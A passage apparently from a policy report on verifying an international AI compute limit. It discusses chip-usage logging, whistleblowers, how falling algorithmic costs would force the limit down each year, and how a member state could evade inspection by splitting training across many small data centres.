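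A country could also show what its chips had been doing by keeping a detailed log. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. They could then add up the hours each chip had spent on approved work. If a country had a million H100s and could account for only 95% of their time, the missing 5% could still perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the estimated total used to train Grok 4.

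People may notice violations that instruments don't detect. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and rewards for whistleblowers to work well for many kinds of violation. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money and received $83 million between them. In a joint project, colleagues from many countries might also notice if a dozen of one member's best engineers left at once. But reports help only if someone acts on them. Veerman reported Khan, but his employer eventually dismissed him and Khan got away.

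Better algorithms make all of this harder each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2029 could match a 2026 run 27 times as large. To keep the same models out of reach, the project would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year. The last column below shows how long a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take to exceed the lowered limit.

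| Year | Limit that stops the same models | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years 8 months |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3½ months |

The decline would be slower if the project made most of the advances itself and kept them secret, and faster if AI systems took over the research. The project would also benefit from its own advances, so a rival with 10,000 chips would probably stay behind. That would reassure members who mainly wanted to keep their lead, but not those who feared what any model of a certain strength could do.

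Splitting the work among several sites would also help a member cheat. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. A government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than a run in one place. To catch such a run, inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centres, of which there are far more.

MacAskill's draft lets the project change the limit, but each reduction would affect more companies and universities. By 2029, on these figures, a member country would need permission to train even some models that use less than twice the computing GPT-4 did.
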